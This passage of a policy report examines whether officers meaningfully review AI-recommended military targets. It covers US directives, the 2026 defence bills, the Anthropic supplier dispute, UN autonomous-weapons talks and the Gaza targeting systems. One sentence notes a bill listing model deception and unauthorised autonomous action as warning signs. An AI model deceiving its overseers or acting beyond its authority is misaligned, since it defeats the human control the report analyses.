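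Publishing the joint text would settle most of these questions. The Joint Staff has released an earlier edition of the manual, giving a complete copy to a requester at the Council on Foreign Relations after 154 days. Secrecy is a particular problem for AI because outsiders often cannot see how the software reaches its results either. DiNapoli cites *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks about the problems of combining government secrecy with opaque AI.

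### Approval or monitoring at the targeting desk

Wondrasek reads the new edition as changing the officer's job. On this reading, commanders used to approve each engagement in advance, but now they supervise what the AI proposes and may have only seconds to veto it. Another possible reading is that the Joint Chiefs have described where technology is going without changing the current rules.

In practice, requiring approval differs from monitoring in what happens to targets that nobody has time to check. Suppose software proposes 40 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check one properly, so the officer can check 12. The other 28 wait if each strike needs approval, but go ahead unchecked if the officer only monitors. If 1 proposal in 20 contains an error that a proper check would reveal, about 11 wrong targets would get through in an eight-hour shift under monitoring. Requiring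 approval prevents this only if the officer's superiors tolerate the queue. An officer who feels obliged to clear all 40 has 90 seconds for each and will miss some of the same errors.

Monitoring could also have advantages. Wondrasek cites the security scholar Craig Albert, who describes monitors watching for changes around a target, such as civilians suddenly gathering there. They could notice families moving into a building after a strike on it was approved. But an officer can approve a strike and then keep watching, so this is a reason to add monitoring to approval rather than replace approval with monitoring.

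For attacks, the published evidence favours the more modest interpretation. According to Amoussou, people still initiate actions under the present rules, and the passage about AI describes a possible future. The directive also supports this interpretation. Doctrine cannot cancel the directive, so a targeting manual alone could not limit an officer's role to objecting to attacks. A system that attacks unless an officer objects is a supervised autonomous weapon. Using one to strike buildings in a town would not qualify for the exemptions for defence, so three senior officials would have to approve it first, unless the deputy secretary waived the review.

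On the modest interpretation, the officer's authority and duties stay the same for now. Nobody may treat silence as consent to a strike. An officer who wants another half-hour to examine a recommendation can cite the doctrine's warning about over-reliance, but the warning does not oblige a superior to grant the time.

Wondrasek's interpretation is more plausible for the steps before the attack, because the directive barely covers them and the reported wording is broad enough to include them. Software could start the search, assemble the folder, request more imagery and propose an aircraft, while people intervened only when something looked wrong. The officer would still press "approve" at the end, but might be the first person to examine the case. The 2018 procedure relies on an analyst having already identified the building and a board having challenged that identification. If the officer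 can no longer assume this, they have to find out which of those steps a person performed, and they need the authority to send the target back if no person performed either.

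## Who can make the requirement binding in the United States

An officer who wants to send a target back for a proper check is in a much stronger position if the check is compulsory. The public versions of Directive 3000.09 and the targeting manual do not require one for software that only recommends targets. The president could require it by order, Congress could require it by law, and the companies that supply the software could try to require it by contract. Any of these rules might require a person to examine the evidence before approving a strike, or might only require someone's name on the approval. A requirement for a name is much easier to write and to verify afterwards, and most of the wording proposed in 2026 requires little more.

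### The president's order

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review of the directive every year. No updated version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can consult. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the joint targeting manual in April. Outsiders cannot tell whether a newer version would change the rule on human judgment.

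The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted. It never mentions human judgment, and it uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" only once, in a complaint that rival countries have little regard for such oversight. The updated directive must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy, much of which is about adopting AI faster.

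That policy requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An officer can meet this definition by watching the software and stepping in when something goes wrong, without approving anything, so it fits a human on the loop as well as one in the loop. Commanders also remain accountable under the memorandum, but the obligations it lists concern free speech, surveillance and privacy, and it doesn't mention mistaken strikes.

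Other parts could help reviewers indirectly. Officials had 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI and a curriculum that teaches staff what current systems can and cannot do. An officer who has learned how a detection model fails is more likely to question a high score when it is unreliable.

A president could order a real check, and the order would quickly bind the whole chain of command, but it would last only as long as a president wanted it to. The White House's 2013 rules for drone strikes required near certainty, which nobody can honestly reach without looking at the evidence, but those rules lasted only until 2017. NSPM-11 itself rescinds an earlier president's memorandum on AI, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an updated directive did require a careful check, neither an officer punished for insisting on one nor the family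 of someone killed without one could sue on the basis of the memorandum.

### What the Pentagon already has to tell Congress

Congress has so far mostly asked for information. Its usual vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises most defence spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list three duties that recent acts have imposed on the Pentagon in connection with Directive 3000.09:

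- It must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why it made the change.
- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including any that skipped the senior review.
- It must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving that review, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

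Some members of Congress should therefore learn of a new directive even if the public does not. The waiver notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. The Pentagon does not have to send a new notice when a waiver runs longer than expected, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues point out.

These duties concern autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 also has a provision more relevant to decision-support systems. It orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles, and to apply it to all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users. A targeting tool that 60 people use at one headquarters might not, even if they approve most of the strikes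 in a war.

Congress set no minimum score that a system must reach. If the assessors found that reviewers approve each target in ten seconds, the act would not require anyone to slow them down.

### The Senate committee's clauses

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to regulate the use of force itself. The committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill contains a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense", according to Bill Sponsor's online copy, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

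The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of the wording on AI follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The text starts from the directive's familiar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists what the systems must allow, which is more than the directive does to explain the phrase. Whether each clause would produce a real check depends on what an officer could get away with:

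| The committee's requirement | Could an officer approve a target unread and still comply? |
|---|---|
| Personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably, unless the Pentagon defines "appropriate" strictly |
| People can supervise the system, intervene and end the use of force | Yes, because nobody has to use these powers |
| People can take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms | Yes |
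| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Yes, though they would have something to examine |
| The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | Yes, but an inspector might find out later |
| Operation complies with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement | No, if a check was feasible |

The clause on records is the most promising. Suppose the system also logs which evidence each officer opened, and officers skip the drone video in one approval out of ten. An inspector who drew 30 approvals at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. But the Arms Control Association describes the clause as covering the data and logic behind the selection of a target, and it isn't clear that this includes what the officer looked at or for how long. For an opaque model, the recorded "logic" may be only a score and a list of inputs, which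 would be of little use to an investigator.

The committee also borrowed substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) defines its standard partly as the ability to supervise a system, intervene and end its use of force, but it ties human responsibility to what is "appropriate given system design". The official text on GovInfo also requires supervision only "to the maximum extent practicable". These qualifiers could defeat the bill's purpose by allowing a system's design to excuse a lack of supervision. For example, nobody can supervise a drone in flight if engineers design it to operate without a radio link. If the final law kept the qualifiers, the people who write the specifications would have considerable influence over how much supervision it required.

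Coons and Reed's own draft, released by the U.S. Senate (2026), has a more useful idea. The defence secretary would sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, apart from exempted ones, by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risks to troops and civilians. The Pentagon could then require a long human review for a building in a town and a much shorter one for a warship in open water. Since the draft covers any "artificial intelligence capability" and not just weapons, it could apply to software like Maven. Its weakness is that the secretary would decide each system's level.

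The committee would also write the existing senior review into law and have the Pentagon's operational testing office make sure systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. That office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so it might lose the staff it needs for this work.

Another provision would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an officer stopped a strike after noticing that the proposed target was a school, that could count as a near miss, and a collection of such cases might show how often human review works. But the numbers would be easy to misread, because a unit that approved every target would report no near misses of this kind and look safer than a unit that checked carefully.

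The committee's text would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", without the qualifier "appropriate". The prohibition does not cover advice that precedes the decision. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so software could apparently still draft the list of targets as long as a person decided to launch.

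The draft would also forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee still largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### The House's wider reach

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12. The bill is less detailed but clearly covers systems that give advice. The *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft of the bill's technology provisions, contains a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to the wording quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, it applies to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The examples include software for developing targets,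 matching weapons to them and recommending attacks.

Maven does all of these things, so the Pentagon would have to write rules for the same detection model both at a command post and in an armed drone.

The Pentagon would decide the content of those rules and would have a year to update its policy. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the update would have to preserve existing human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The Pentagon could satisfy this with a form that has a box for each name. It would help investigators after a wrong strike, but it would give the officer who signs it no extra time or evidence. A law combining the House's scope with the Senate's records would be considerably better than either committee's version.

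Members of Congress introduced several other bills in the summer of 2026. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, introduced in the House by Don Beyer, would cover autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems and require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". Replacing "judgment" with "command responsibility" shifts the emphasis from what a person considers before a strike to who answers for it afterwards. Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, concerns the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Another bill, published by GovInfo, lists worrying changes in a model's behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. This could matter to a reviewing officer, who would have reason to check a model's suggestions more closely after learning that an updated version had started to behave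 differently.

### The bill in December

None of these provisions became law in the summer. On 30 June the House voted 224 to 198 against the terms for debating its defence bill. Those terms would also have attached a disputed bill on voter eligibility, so the vote is poor evidence of what members think about AI. On 14 July a motion to take up the Senate's version received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion on 27 July to take up the bill.

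A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December, 68 days after the fiscal year began. It was then still a bill without a number, and therefore not law. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The Congressional Research Service calculates that defence authorisation acts since the 1970s have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began.

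The early titles of the December bill treat autonomy mainly as a matter of equipment, including standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's clauses on human oversight or the House committee's provision on planning software survived the negotiations. In July, Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final wording might differ substantially from what the committees had approved. The June texts therefore show what the two committees wanted but can't be cited as current law.

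### Whether to fix a minimum by law

The main reason to legislate is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. If an officer's right to see the evidence depends on a Pentagon policy, the department can withdraw that right when it becomes inconvenient, probably during a war. Congress can repeal a statute too, but only in public and with a majority in both chambers.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine another reason. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. Software can consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. If Clark is right, a force that replaces a planning staff with a program loses some checks that never needed a rule, and a statute would have to restore them.

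Legislators also have more reason to put the Pentagon's obligations into law when they trust the department less. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon over the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. Among outside groups, the Center for American Progress called for robust rules in the 2027 act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, and Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the Senate draft in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

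Opponents of a tight minimum worry that the law would go out of date. Retired Air Force general Bill Bender told the magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but doubted that lawmakers would loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improved. In a strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. A badly written minimum could also lead directly to deaths. If the law required five minutes of review for every target, a base under rocket fire would have to break the law to respond before the rockets landed.

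Basumallik and colleagues suggest writing all or part of the directive into law, possibly with a power to waive it. If Congress chooses detailed rules, they would consider having the rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. The expiry date seems risky, because Congress failed to pass the 2027 act before the fiscal year began, and the minimum would lapse if a renewal were similarly late. A safer way to avoid outdated rules is to legislate requirements that apply however good the software becomes, such as that an officer must see the evidence for a target and be free to refuse it.

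A minimum review time also has to be long enough to matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a five-second rule for autonomous weapons. If Congress applied that rule to AI-recommended targets, one officer could still lawfully approve 720 of them in an hour.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An article on the law and security site Just Security names two causes besides automation bias. Operators can favour information that confirms what they already believe, and they can gradually lose the skills they would need to disagree. Although no statute can make an officer pay attention, it can forbid workloads that make attention impossible and require records that show when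 nobody examined a suggested target.

US courts have generally declined to review the military's choice of targets, so Congress would rely mostly on hearings and its control of funding to enforce the law. For example, one section of the Senate's 2027 bill would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress received a briefing about a laboratory project. Congress could similarly hold back travel money until the Pentagon handed over target-selection records.

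### Suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

The companies that supply AI have also tried to set limits. In February 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude model powered Maven's language tools, fell out with the Pentagon over contract limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

PureSource News, an anonymous news aggregator and therefore a weak source, reports that the administration cancelled all federal contracts with Anthropic and called the company a supply-chain risk. It also reports that Anthropic challenged the cancellation in two lawsuits, and that the National Security Agency still received a waiver to use the company's Claude Mythos model.

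NSPM-11, which the president signed about four months after the dispute began, shows the government's position most clearly. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A serious argument for this requirement is that if a supplier switched off a targeting program during a battle because it objected to how the army was using it, officers would have to fall back on slower methods they had stopped practising, and they might hit more wrong buildings. The memorandum also appeals to the constitutional chain of command, in which elected leaders and their officers decide how to fight. Voters do not choose a supplier's executives, and those executives may not know the classified facts behind an operation.

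One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. If its tests show that the model invents details when summarising intelligence reports, the developer has good reason to refuse to sell it for unsupervised targeting, just as a drug company may refuse to sell a medicine for a use it knows to be dangerous. This conflicts less than it seems to with the argument against such limits, because a limit that both sides accept before the sale does not surprise anyone in battle the way a hidden off switch might.

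The memorandum does not clearly separate the two. A clause that rules out some uses could count as a power to "prevent use", in which case agencies would have to keep it out of their contracts. The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. Exceptions can last no more than a year. A supplier that insisted on strict conditions would therefore risk its other government work too.

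A limit on autonomous weapons might not have changed reviewers' work, even if the Pentagon had accepted it. In Maven, a person makes the final click, so the system would comply with such a limit however quickly that person clicked. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" would add nothing to the duties that the law of armed conflict already imposes. To secure a real check, a supplier would need much more specific terms. For example, the contract could require the software to keep the "approve" button inactive until the officer has opened the evidence, and to record how long the evidence was on the screen.

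The company that makes the language model is poorly placed to demand this, because it doesn't design the screen on which officers approve targets. Palantir is closer to that part of Maven and could offer such a button, but the Pentagon would have to want it. Under NSPM-11, a supplier also could not materially change a system in use without the government's approval.

Suppliers are also replaceable, so a company that refuses can keep its own product out of a war but cannot make the army check its targets. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over, and in 2026 the Pentagon responded to its dispute with Anthropic by planning to switch to other models. NSPM-11 orders agencies to speed up the purchase of advanced models from several vendors, so one vendor's refusal will matter even less.

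Anthropic's refusal may have had more influence in Congress than in the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law links the Senate committee's proposed restrictions to the company's fears about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The lawsuits are about how the government treated a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require officers to open the drone video before approving a strike.

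## Human control in other countries' rules and at the United Nations

An Australian officer who has to act on a recommendation from American software works under Australian law and policy, and is not bound by rules that Congress passes. The officer is also subject to whatever the allies have agreed and to any rules that come out of the United Nations. Many governments and campaigners want national rules, allied agreements and UN rules all to rest on one standard, meaningful human control.

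### Four conditions for meaningful control

Meaningful human control requires a person to understand a use of force well enough to judge it, be able to refuse it, and answer for it. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013 and continued that work in a later paper on target profiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed out that the phrase let diplomats discuss what people should do without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins, but they also called it a placeholder that still needed precise content.

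An inspector who wanted to know whether an officer had this kind of control over an approval could look for four things:

- Understanding: the officer can explain what the system looks for, what evidence it used in this case and where it tends to fail.
- Time: the officer had long enough to examine that evidence, including anything that pointed the other way.
- Power to refuse: the strike could not go ahead without the officer, and refusing was no harder than approving.
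- Answerability: a record names the officer, and someone with authority reviews the decision afterwards.

Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of control. It also treats accountability as dependent on control.

### Why the United States avoids the phrase

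US officials prefer "judgment" to "control" partly because "control" suggests closer supervision than many guided missiles allow. They also object that an operator can have plenty of control over a weapon while exercising almost no judgment. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US delegation described an operator who controls every part of a weapon but presses a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike.

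The example is good, but it hardly counts against *meaningful* control, because the reflexive operator would not meet the conditions of understanding and time. The objection about missiles is stronger, but it concerns what happens after launch. Software such as Maven does not prevent an officer from looking at the evidence before anyone fires. The Pentagon may also care that putting "meaningful" in a treaty would give other governments a say in what the word requires, whereas the Pentagon alone decides what is "appropriate" under its directive.

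### Ninety seconds with an ally's recommendation

The Australian Army article about a commander with ninety seconds, published by The Cove, describes an allied system that recommends a target at 2.47 in the morning with a confidence score of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list that the operations centre has been working through since the previous shift. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours establishing the target's pattern of life (its usual movements and routines), but the Australian officer has met none of the cell's members. An Australian legal officer on one radio has thirty seconds to give advice, and an allied lawyer is on another.

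The officer asks the Australian lawyer whether they are operating to the ally's standard or their own. After the lawyer answers, the officer asks the allied cell an improvised question and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, and the officer keeps thinking about it for six months.

Sixteen hours of video would take 640 times as long to watch as the officer has. So the officer can't review the evidence and can only decide whether to trust the people and software that did. The wordings that various countries have adopted give little help with this:

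| Whose rule | Wording | What it requires of the officer here |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | "Appropriate human oversight"; "context-appropriate human involvement" | Some involvement, with no set check or minimum time |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility | Care, and a person who is responsible |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles, proportionate controls | Obedience to the law, with no published standard for AI recommendations |
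| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgment, though the directive largely leaves out software that only advises |
| China | Weapons stay under human control and people can stop them | Nothing specific about advice |
| Russia | Human control in forms that each state chooses | Whatever national orders require |

Britain's wording is the closest to the campaigners'. *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, its defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI, uses the phrase "meaningful human control" but says this is to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry allows that involvement to be either supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. JSP 936, a ministry rulebook whose current version dates from November 2024, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". A British officer facing the decision at 2.47 could argue that the allied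 cell's sixteen hours of work made a quick approval appropriate to the context, while another could argue that the unfamiliar system called for more involvement than usual. Neither would clearly be wrong, so the wording does not settle whether the officer should approve.

British forces are also trying to make such decisions faster. In 2025 they tested Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, at a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its backers presented it as a way to shorten the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

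NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The responsibility principle would be easy to satisfy at 2.47, because everyone knows who authorised the strike. It's less clear what the "care" it calls for would have required. Another principle, explainability and traceability, gives the officer a reason to ask how the system arrived at a score of 0.94, but an ally can accept that principle and still be unable to explain the score within ninety seconds.

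Australia's policy of March 2026 requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. This does not obviously help when the tool belongs to an ally, since Australia may never have bought or tested it. An article in The Cove finds no standard in published Australian doctrine for acting on an AI-derived recommendation. In practice, Australian commanders follow whichever standard the ally has built into the tool. The article does not recommend meaningful human control as a separate Australian standard, partly because Australia must be able to work with American and British forces.

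The four conditions give a clearer result for this officer. The officer is answerable and has the legal power to refuse. The article ends with a reminder that readers can say no, but refusing an ally in the middle of an operation may have consequences that approving does not. The officer mostly lacks an understanding of the system, because it belongs to the ally, and also lacks time, unless the officer already knew the case.

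The target had been on the list since the previous shift, so someone could have shown the officer the main evidence and the main doubts hours before the window opened. Ninety seconds might then have been enough to ask what had changed. It also matters whether the window was really that short. If the target was about to launch a missile, delay would have led to deaths. But Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force should not create time pressure by its own choice of method and then use that pressure to excuse checks it failed to make. This seems like the right reading of "feasible", and it would require the officer's superiors to explain why the decision could not wait.

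### What China and Russia accept

China and Russia both endorse human control, but in forms that leave their armed forces a lot of freedom. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It listed five features of the unacceptable kind: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch would be acceptable. Software that suggests targets for an officer to approve is far from meeting China's definition of unacceptable.

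At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important way to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Russia wants each state to choose the forms and methods of control, and it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It also argued that these weapons could reduce harm. If each state sets its own standard, an outsider could never show that a state's control was inadequate.

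At the same meeting, China supported continuing to develop rules for new weapons, as long as everyone could accept the next mandate. This position is more open than Russia's but commits China to very little.

### Three years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few of them can block the rest. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group met for ten days a year, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

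In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states. The passages quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) call the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and say the 42 states are ready to begin. The statement was about procedure, although The Cove describes these states as advocates of meaningful human control. The rolling text used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates at the same session were still debating what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Governments can therefore support negotiations without agreeing on how much control a person must have.

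During the March 2026 session, the number of states backing negotiations on the text rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The draft then under discussion, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), included a rule against states making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. It treated context-appropriate judgment and control as a way to make the use of autonomous weapons lawful, ThePrint reported.

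On the last day of the talks, 4 September 2026, opposition from the US and Russia put agreement on the text in doubt, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). According to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), US and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the document in private. They removed the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that states consider ethics. They also removed a provision that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

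That provision was the closest the talks came to a rule on human confirmation. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the discussions and on documents it had seen. Neither government responded to its questions. Austria's statement a week later supports part of the account. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

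Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, drew on the same investigation to note that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble those the two delegations removed. The US position is not contradictory, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive but could not do the same with a treaty. The published directive also does not require a review of each target, so the removed provision would have gone further than US policy on that point.

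The group adopted the remaining text by consensus. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Before joining the consensus, however, Türkiye said, according to a UN transcript, that these references set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

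### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiating a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts supporters at the conference's mid-point, including states that were only open to negotiating.

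The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting is done. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which prefers voluntary norms, and Russia, which considers existing law adequate. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

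Both reactions are understandable. The group must now write an instrument, where before it only had to formulate elements of one. But the final text still needs consensus, so the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028. Governments would also have to ratify any protocol, so the officer with ninety seconds is unlikely to get a new binding rule from the Geneva talks this decade.

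### How far the talks reach software that advises

Decision-support systems are mostly outside these negotiations. The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results, without intervention by its human operator. A system that needs a person to approve each strike doesn't fit that description, because the approval is an intervention.

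Two features of the wording could make some targeting software count as an autonomous weapon. One is the word "capable". In den Bosch recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If engineers connected a targeting program to a missile launcher and included a setting that skips the officer's approval, the combination would seem to count on the chair's reading, even while the setting is off.

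The other is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, Sari argues, a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers might form an autonomous weapon in combinations that change from day to day. Targeting software could then need a legal review merely because it might feed into such a network. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old, and Sari doubts that states have settled the matter. Even on Sari's reading, a legal review of the software would not give more time or evidence to the officer reviewing its suggested targets.

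The chair clarified that a "specific group of targets" in the text means particular targets that people have identified themselves, so approving a class of targets is not enough. His reading matches the Pentagon's.

The Red Cross would restrict autonomous weapons much further. Its August 2026 working paper, described by the ICRC (2026), recommends banning those that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack a warehouse, which becomes a target only through its use, so a person would have to decide whether to attack it. But software could still recommend the warehouse, and the rule would not govern how the person checked the recommendation.

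### A voluntary declaration and a call to stop

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers software that only gives advice, because it applies to military AI in general. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it, including Britain and Australia but not China or Russia. Its most useful commitment for an officer reviewing targets is that states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits well enough to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. An officer with that training would know what the software's score for a target leaves out. However, the declaration doesn't give the officer a right to see the evidence behind the score, and it isn't legally binding.

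Human Rights Watch objects that initiatives of this kind address "responsibility" only in the abstract and may obscure duties that states already have. In June 2026, for informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva, it and Stop Killer Robots proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had rules to ensure, among other things, that systems are explainable and traceable and do not rely on unreliable data. The briefing covers decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to the treaty talks.

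The moratorium's scope depends on what "basis" means. If software flags a building and an analyst then establishes from separate evidence that it holds rockets, the software arguably prompted the investigation but was not the basis of the decision. On that reading, the moratorium would ban only approvals that rest on the software's output alone, which are already hard to defend under the duty to verify targets. If "basis" covers any contribution, armies would also have to switch off tools that might warn them about a nearby school. The moratorium has no end date, and after more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, armies could reasonably expect it to last a long time.

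No government that relies heavily on such software appears to have accepted the call, and the Pentagon has since continued to extend Maven to more users. Governments would find a narrower demand harder to refuse. Those that insist a person already makes every decision could agree to record what evidence that person saw and how long they had to consider it.

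## What approval consisted of in Gaza and Iran

Israel and the United States both say that people decide whether to attack the targets their software suggests. Neither has published records of what those people saw or how long they looked. Most of what outsiders know about approval in Gaza comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously. For Iran, outsiders have officials' figures on the speed of the strikes and leaked accounts of one attack, which hit a school in the city of Minab.

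### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

The Israeli Air Force ran out of targets in Gaza in 2014 and again in 2021. The military's intelligence directorate set up a targets division in 2019 to deal with the shortage. The division uses an AI system called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy and recommends them as targets. An analyst then decides whether to pass each recommendation to forces in the field. A second system, Lavender, lists men whom it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. Officers who described the war that began in October 2023 said the Gospel identified buildings as targets and Lavender identified people.

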